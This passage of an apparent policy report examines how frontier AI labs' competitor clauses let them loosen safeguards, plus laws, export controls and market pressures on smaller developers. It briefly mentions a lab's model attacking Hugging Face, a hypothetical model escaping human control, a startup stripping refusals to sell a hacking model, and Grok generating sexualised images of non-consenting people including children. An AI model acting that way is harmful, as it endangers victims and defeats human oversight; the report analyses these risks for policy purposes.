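| OpenAI | April 2025 | Built or released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards | Reduce its own safeguards in that area, under several conditions |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Come close enough to end Anthropic's "significant lead" | Stop delaying a highly capable model |
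| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | Made a similarly capable model public with weaker safeguards | Treat its own release as adding less risk |

#### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI added its clause on 15 April 2025 in a new version of its Preparedness Framework. The framework classes a dangerous capability as High or Critical. If another leading developer builds or releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguard requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that the other developer has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, share information to support its claim and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

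Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might now release a model with a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause in OpenAI's policy lets the company reduce its safeguards but not abandon them, and they must remain more protective than the rival's. That requirement is easy to meet if the rival has almost no safeguards. The main constraint therefore has to be the clause's condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

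In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work on new models, although Moonshot AI had recently released Kimi K3, a capable model with weak safeguards. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that Anthropic had said days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited its models' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level. These dangers came from OpenAI's own models, so Moonshot's weak safeguards did not reduce them.

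OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it still directed readers to the April 2025 version.

#### Anthropic's condition

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has included an exception for competitors' actions since 2023, and that exception has become broader. According to Williams and colleagues, the first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

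Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed the basic promise. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had previously committed to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Now it promises to delay only under certain conditions. The current version, 3.4, of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes two situations in which it would do so:

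- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

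A model counts as "highly capable" here only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automated research. Skill at hacking, which was Anthropic's reason for restricting Claude Mythos Preview, is therefore not enough to meet the condition.

Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is the most important case here. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases the promises don't cover. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. It must also publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, and how this affected its decision.

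A smaller firm could affect the first promise without releasing anything, just by getting close enough that Anthropic no longer believed it had a significant lead. The policy doesn't define a significant lead in months, so Anthropic could interpret it to include or exclude a gap in automated research like the 4 to 7 months that AISI found in hacking.

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that all the labs "succumb to the incentives", and blamed them for the race because they had not pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who took significant responsibility for Anthropic's policy change and published with the new policy, replies to the expected criticism. It points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had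 warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. But it concedes that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

#### Google DeepMind's comparison

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes the comparison in its ordinary risk assessment. Before releasing a model that people could misuse for something such as a cyberattack, the company may consider whether another public model is as capable and has less effective safeguards. If so, it reasons, its own release is less likely to add much risk. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind does not make this depend on announcing the comparison or keeping its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

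The framework does not list rivals' safeguards as a factor in judging whether a model that can automate AI research is safe to deploy. This distinction makes sense because a criminal who can already get help from one model may gain little from a second, but a second model that escapes human control is an additional danger.

### The case for judging risk against competitors

Anthropic's main argument is that safety depends on what all developers do. If one careful lab stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful lab would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and some of its influence over policy. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI argues more narrowly that a rival's unsafe release limits how much its own safeguards can achieve.

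Williams and colleagues agree that this is intuitively reasonable. Safeguards take money and time, and a company may question paying for ones that no longer make the world noticeably safer. They add that companies may worry about falling behind commercially, although that reason appears in none of the frameworks.

The argument that a rival's release makes a lab's safeguards pointless is strongest for deliberate misuse. Suppose 100 people want a model's help with an attack, and a lab's safeguards stop 90 of them. If all 90 know about a startup's unprotected model, can run it and find it just as useful, the lab's safeguards prevent nothing. If only 60 of them would switch, removing the safeguards would give the other 30 help with an attack.

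Williams and colleagues doubt that every attacker would switch. Attackers may not know which model is the most dangerous and may use a famous one instead. Some open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, are also hard to run. Two unprotected models may be more useful together than either alone, because they have different strengths. Williams and colleagues think this last problem is the most likely of the three to defeat the companies' argument.

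#### Accidents grow with the number of users

The argument is much weaker for accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice or encouraging someone to commit suicide, because the people harmed are ordinary users who were not looking for an unsafe product. Suppose an unprotected chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000. A startup with 2 million users would harm 20 people. If a lab with 500 million users then removed the same protections, it would harm another 5,000. The startup's release would therefore barely reduce the value of the lab's safeguards.

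A startup's unsafe product may do limited damage by itself, but the indirect damage could be far greater if it leads a company with hundreds of millions of users to relax its own safety restrictions.

Risks from models that act on their own also add up. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one unsafe model has a 1% chance of escaping human control. A second such model roughly doubles the chance that at least one escapes, and the two might make each other more dangerous.

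#### Why a rival's safeguards are hard to judge

A lab that wants to use a competitor clause honestly has to know what the other model can do and how well its developer has protected it. Williams and colleagues point out that labs have trouble determining what even their own models can do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards while it was still working out whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. For a competitor's model, a lab may have only published test results, which can be incomplete or exaggerated.

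Kimi K3's general test scores were close to Claude Fable 5's, so a lab might have assumed that an equally dangerous hacking tool was now public. If the lab had relaxed its safeguards for that reason, it would have released something considerably more dangerous than K3.

Safeguards are even harder to compare. Developers keep some of them secret, and two companies can reach similar levels of protection by different methods. Testing the finished product may also miss precautions that the developer took before release. Open-weight models are easier to assess, because anyone can download one and test what it refuses. A lab could therefore make its strongest case for relaxing its own precautions after a competitor's open-weight release, at least for misuse. But commercial pressure would give the lab a reason to overrate its own safeguards relative to its competitor's.

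#### Small changes that accumulate

Even if labs assess risk accurately, their safeguards could gradually weaken. Suppose each lab accepts a 10% increase over the level of risk it finds, because 10% seems small. After ten such decisions, the risk would be about 2.6 times its original level, though no single increase looked large. Williams and colleagues also describe a faster version, in which one careless developer leads many others to lower their safeguards at once.

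They doubt that other industries would accept this reasoning. A regulator would be unlikely to let an airline take fewer precautions because a competitor had killed more passengers. Courts might not accept it either. A lab that removed a safeguard it had installed would struggle to claim that the danger was unforeseeable. Some courts also hold each contributor to a harm liable, even if the harm would have happened without that contributor.

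These objections still leave room for a lab to consider its competitors. If a capability is freely available and everyone who wants to misuse it knows where to find it, a burdensome safeguard against misuse may do very little. The companies' case would be stronger if someone outside the company had to confirm that these conditions held. Anthropic comes closest by requiring approval from its board and trust, but neither is as independent of the company as a regulator would be.

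### Releases after Kimi K3

A large lab can also respond to a smaller rival by releasing a better model sooner. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026. It came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Claude Opus 4.8. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place. Google also introduced new models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, notable mainly for its speed and efficiency.

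Some commentators suspected that American labs kept finished models in reserve and released them when a competitor caught up, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, found the sequence of events consistent with this strategy but knew of no public evidence confirming it.

Opus 5 must have been finished or nearly finished when K3 appeared, but that doesn't mean Anthropic was holding it back. Labs test a model and prepare for its launch after training it, so a company that releases models often will usually have one waiting. Launches are also likely to coincide when several companies release models often. If each of three labs launches a notable model every five weeks on average, and they choose their dates independently, there is about a 49% chance that at least one will launch in any given week.

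The American labs had some reason to hurry. K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5. Customers can easily switch models on the marketplace OpenRouter, where Taboga estimated that closed models from the four leading American labs fell from 62% of traffic in January 2026 to 23% in July. Total usage of those models there still almost tripled because the market grew so quickly.

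Investors seemed to think that K3 threatened other Chinese developers more than it threatened OpenAI and Anthropic. Between 15 and 17 July, shares in Zhipu AI fell by 35.1% and those in MiniMax by 17.1%, while futures linked to the value of OpenAI fell by 5.0% and those linked to Anthropic by 1.8%. Taboga warns against attributing these falls to K3 alone, since they coincided with company earnings reports, a wider fall in semiconductor shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Moonshot could not serve everyone who wanted its model and within days stopped accepting new subscriptions, which gave its competitors some relief.

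Large labs have models that the public can't use, such as GPT-6.1 Astra. But the commentators' theory requires a model that the lab had finished and was saving for a commercial emergency, not one that it considered unsafe. Nothing public shows that Opus 5 was such a model.

The launch date matters less for safety than what Anthropic did to meet it. K3, a startup's release, would have made a larger lab less careful if it led Anthropic to move Opus 5's launch forward and cut its testing short, but it had no effect if Anthropic had planned a late July release all along. A launch schedule from before 16 July, and the dates on which Anthropic planned and finished its safety tests, would show which happened.

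## What restrains smaller developers

If a startup's release can make a larger lab less careful, it matters a lot whether anything stops the startup first. American lawmakers wrote their AI safety laws for the largest developers and deliberately excluded most startups.

### Whom the laws cover

California, New York and Illinois have passed nearly identical laws on "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Any firm that trains one is a frontier developer. If the firm and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties. Both thresholds appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the Californian law, in the amended RAISE Act printed by the New York State Senate (2026), and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence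 Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The European Union's AI Act sets no revenue threshold for its rules on general-purpose models and applies them to models trained with far less computing power, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Law | Computing operations used in training | Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | $500 million | January 2026 |
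| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | $500 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | More than 10^26 | $500 million | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | About 10^23 for basic duties, 10^25 for the strictest | None | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

In the three states, every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, tell the authorities about serious safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must also publish a plan for managing those risks and follow it. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for a repeat violation in the other two states. Fines of this size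 would barely affect a firm that expects to earn $50 million from a release, like the ones in the earlier example.

None of the three laws forbids a firm to release a dangerous model. The version of New York's law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 did ban large developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it also covered models distilled from frontier models. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version dropped both provisions three months later. A startup that trains a model on a stronger model's answers now seems to have to count only its own computing, not the computing used to develop the stronger model.

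The laws are stricter than the large labs' own policies on one point. The laws' definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if people can already find it in a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't claim this exception just because a rival's model already gives out the same information.

California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but also that such companies' models might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The state's technology department must review the law's definitions every year from 2027. Even if the definitions stay the same, more firms will cross the computing threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections of about 30 models above it by 2027 and more than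 200 by 2030, compared with a handful today. But a startup that crosses the threshold will still be exempt from the heavier duties until its revenue reaches $500 million.

### A startup that fine-tunes a strong open model

Suppose a startup with $20 million in revenue downloads a Chinese open-weight model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train. That is roughly the most computing any Chinese developer had used by October 2026, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The startup trains the model further on hacking exercises, removes its refusals and sells the result. The extra training takes 10^24 operations, which would cost about $1.4 million on chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour.

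Under the three American state laws, the startup has to add its own computing to the original developer's. The total is 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold, so none of the laws applies to the startup's model or to the original.

The original model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, so the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk" and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. The startup takes on duties of its own only if its modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. A third would be 6.7 × 10^24 operations and would cost more than $9 million, and the startup has used 5%. If it crossed that threshold, it would have to meet all the systemic-risk duties itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). It could also become responsible if the original developer had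 explicitly excluded use in the EU.

The startup would still have to obey ordinary law, including computer crime law, and the EU's rules for AI products might apply to what it sells. But no developer in this example has to show an American state that the modified model is safe, even though the startup may have restored the very capability that a cautious developer removed, as Moonshot removed hacking ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

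A startup that fine-tunes a model trained with more than 10^26 operations might become a frontier developer, even if the fine-tuning is light, because the original training counts towards the total. Cooley advises firms that modify such models to check whether they are frontier developers. If the startup is one, it would have to publish a report and disclose incidents, but not write a safety plan. A firm that only builds a product on someone else's model is outside New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That would seem to exempt most makers of AI agents.

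The European Commission has more discretion, because it can classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities even if the model falls below the threshold. It can also order a developer to recall a model, but a recall has little effect once people have downloaded the weights. The one-third rule comes from guidelines that don't bind the courts.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the two that concern hacking. China would ban exports of AI technology that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if the technology meets certain technical thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Firms would need a licence to export AI technology that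 helps find software flaws. A ministry spokesperson said that such tools could endanger national security if non-state groups obtained them (谢 and 黄, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 2026).

The draft would also require a licence to export the core technology of the most advanced general models, including their weights. According to ChinaTalk, a model would need to meet only one of three thresholds: 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance or usage. Kimi K3 meets the second, so the Chinese rules would cover a startup that the American rules don't. But the rules may be narrower, because The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says that a model above the size threshold must also have been trained on "important data", a legal category for information that could harm national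 security or public safety if leaked.

The controls have generous exceptions. Developers who publish AI technology as open source would get licences automatically, and technology that is already public would be exempt. Selling foreign customers online access to a restricted model would not count as exporting it. A company such as Moonshot could therefore keep publishing weights and selling access. ChinaTalk points out that the exception for public technology gives firms a reason to publish their largest models before the rules take effect.

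The ban on malicious-code technology would be harder to avoid, but it is unclear whether it would cover a general model that happens to be good at hacking. Exporters have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement. The final scope was still undecided on 1 December, according to Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026).

Chinese developers have become more careful all the same. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had weaker offensive hacking skills, and that Alibaba released its newest flagship model without the weights. The headline suggests that the draft export ban was the reason. This is doubtful for Moonshot, which launched Kimi K3.1 Pro only a week after the ministries published the draft. A company can't remove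 material from its training data and retrain a model that quickly, so either Moonshot had decided earlier or officials had told it what was coming. Tencent's release in November also came very soon after the draft.

Z.ai, a startup, reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the model's weights in August, two months before the draft regulation. Developers had other reasons for caution, including misuse. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

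### Suppliers and distributors

A startup usually rents computing power from a cloud provider, sells through an app store and collects money through a payment processor. Any of these companies can drop a customer within a day, without having to prove wrongdoing in court. They have done so mostly over sexual images and hate speech, which embarrass them, and much less over dangers such as hacking.

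Cloud providers can refuse to run a model's training. In May 2022 BleepingComputer reported that Google had banned the training of deepfakes on Colab, which lets people run code on Google's computers, some of them for free. That raised the cost for hobbyists, but anyone with a good graphics card or a few dollars for another provider could continue.

App stores can remove a product from nearly every phone. In April 2024 Apple took down several apps that offered to make nude images of real people, after the news site 404 Media sent it links to them. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 47 such apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's. The stores depend on outsiders to find these apps, and new ones replace those they delete.

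Payment companies have probably restrained smaller developers the most. Civitai is a startup whose users share image-generating models, including many that imitated particular women. In May 2025 its card processor dropped Civitai because of the site's sexual content. That month Civitai banned models and images of real people, citing new laws as well as pressure from payment companies. But 404 Media reported in July that users had copied more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, which doesn't depend on selling such content.

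Hugging Face can also remove models, as it did with GPT-4chan in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about AI research, had made the model by fine-tuning EleutherAI's GPT-J on years of posts from a notoriously offensive section of 4chan. He released it and let it write thousands of posts on the site. Hugging Face blocked downloads, but people had already downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, and copies stayed available elsewhere.

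A startup that builds on a large lab's model can lose access to it. In November 2025 OpenAI cut off FoloToy, a toymaker whose talking teddy bear had discussed sexual topics and told testers where to find knives. FoloToy suspended sales, reviewed the toy and started selling it again within weeks. Open-weight models make this dependence easier to avoid.

No insurer is publicly known to have stopped an AI release. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. If insurers did deny cover, large customers such as hospitals might refuse to buy from an uninsured startup, but this would hardly affect a startup that gives its model away.

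### xAI's image tool

Public anger and regulators may still force a developer to change a product after release. In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI made it easy for users of his social network X to edit any posted photo with its model, Grok. Users quickly began asking Grok to undress women, and sometimes children. OpenAI and Google also had photo-editing technology, but their rules forbade sexualised images of real people without consent.

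The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in that time, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group did not check how many of the images began as photos of real people or whether those people had agreed. The *New York Times*, using its own method, estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or more than two a second.

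| Date in January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | xAI limits image requests on X to paying users |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opens an investigation of X |
| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation of xAI |
| 14 | X announces that Grok will no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing |
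| 26 | The European Commission opens formal proceedings against X |

The correction came about three weeks after the tool's launch and was incomplete. Reuters reporters then uploaded photos of themselves and one another to Grok, stating that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 requests. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's chatbots all refused the same requests.

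xAI is a doubtful example of a small firm. It raised $20 billion in the same month, owned a social network with hundreds of millions of users and belonged to the richest person in the world. It was younger than Google, but it was a large rival releasing what other large firms had ruled out. Musk had also advertised Grok from the beginning as less restricted than its competitors, which makes competition a plausible motive.

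X's size also made it easier for governments to act against. Ofcom and the European Commission could move quickly because they already regulated X as a social network, and Indonesia and Malaysia had a well-known service to block. A startup that published an image model's weights and then shut down would have been much harder to deal with. On the other hand, Apple and Google kept X and Grok in their app stores after three US senators asked them to remove both, and they probably would have been less patient with an unknown developer.

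### Anthropic's delay in 2022

Sometimes a startup holds back voluntarily. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, had a working version of Claude months before ChatGPT appeared. It had raised about $700 million by then, a lot for a new company but very little compared with Google's resources. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it had trained this version in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company did not want to speed up progress in AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told *TIME* that he had feared starting a race.

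OpenAI, which was larger and had Microsoft's backing, released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. According to *The Atlantic*'s 2023 account, OpenAI's leaders rushed the release partly because they had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. This resembles the fear of missing out in Choi and colleagues' model, where a firm releases because it expects its rival to. Anthropic's restraint could not reassure OpenAI because OpenAI didn't know about it. A public promise to wait might have done more to reassure OpenAI, if OpenAI had believed it.

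Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, saying that the gap between Claude and publicly available AI had narrowed. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, told *TIME* in 2024 that he suspected Anthropic had been right to wait before releasing Claude, though he did not consider the question clear-cut. He has since said that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer chatbots by waiting.

In this case a small firm withheld a capability and a larger one released it, the reverse of the usual claim. But Anthropic was an unusual startup, because its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety and several early investors shared their concerns. A founder whose investors wanted a quick return would have found it harder to wait. Amodei's estimate of what Anthropic lost by delaying would not encourage others to do the same.

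### Do smaller firms have weaker safety practices?

Three published indexes compare AI developers, and their results differ on whether size matters. For the *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies on matters such as risk assessment and planning. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models helps produce the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing, testing and users. The table shows the December 2025 editions of these two indexes.

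| Developer | Size | Safety grade | Transparency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Large | Not graded | 95 |
| Anthropic | Large | C+ | 46 |
| Google | Large | C | 41 |
| Amazon | Large | Not graded | 39 |
| OpenAI | Large | C+ | 35 |
| Meta | Large | D | 31 |
| Alibaba | Large | D− | 26 |
| xAI | Large | D | 14 |
| Writer | Smaller | Not graded | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Smaller | Not graded | 66 |
| DeepSeek | Smaller | D | 32 |
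| Mistral | Smaller | Not graded | 18 |
| Midjourney | Smaller | Not graded | 14 |
| Z.ai | Smaller | D | Not scored |

The average transparency score is 40.9 for the eight large companies and 40.4 for the five smaller ones. A company's customers seem to matter more than its size. Writer, AI21 Labs and IBM have the three highest scores, and all three sell to businesses, which want to know what they are buying. The three companies with the best safety grades are all large, but two smaller companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, got the same grade as Meta and xAI and a better one than Alibaba.

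*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 agents and found agent-specific safety documents for only four, two made by OpenAI and one each by Anthropic and Google. For 25 of the 30, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests. A large lab that has just tested a model can write a safety document for an agent built on it with fairly little extra work, while a startup using someone else's model may never have run such tests.

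A company can disclose a great deal about a dangerous product. A high transparency score doesn't mean that anyone outside the company has checked its claims, and it doesn't show whether the company has ever cancelled a release. The indexes also cover only well-known developers, so a five-person startup that fine-tunes an open model and sells it to criminals will not appear in any of them.

### Who gains from restrictions on open models

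OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned American policymakers about powerful open-weight models, which compete with the models they sell. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics suspect the companies of regulatory capture, or using regulation to keep competitors out. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a strategy "based on fear-mongering". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* describes the dispute.

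The laws passed so far give little support to the suspicion that large labs back regulation to burden small rivals. Anthropic backed California's law and OpenAI backed Illinois's, and both put most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A firm with that aim would not choose that threshold. The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 also puts no duties on smaller developers. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. No startup signed the accord, and nobody can enforce it.

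A ban on open weights, by contrast, would not affect Anthropic's own releases, because it doesn't publish its models' weights, and would remove some of its cheapest competitors. OpenAI has released open-weight models, though not its best ones. It says it supports openness within a national framework, but it has not explained how that framework would work. The two companies also supported different rules in Massachusetts, where Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months and OpenAI endorsed a version without that requirement.

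The labs would profit, but that doesn't make their warning false. Amodei is right that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, and the government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 suggest that the danger is growing. Supporters of open models reply that the loss of control is the benefit, since no single company can decide who may use them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can study and modify open models more freely.

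Distillation makes the dispute harder to settle. American officials have accused Chinese companies of using it to steal intellectual property. Advocates of open models fear that a policy based on this view would in practice also restrict models whose developers copied nothing, because a company can't easily prove where its model's abilities came from. A rule based on what a model can do in tests, regardless of who made it or whether its weights are public, would also apply to OpenAI and Anthropic and would be much harder to use against competitors.
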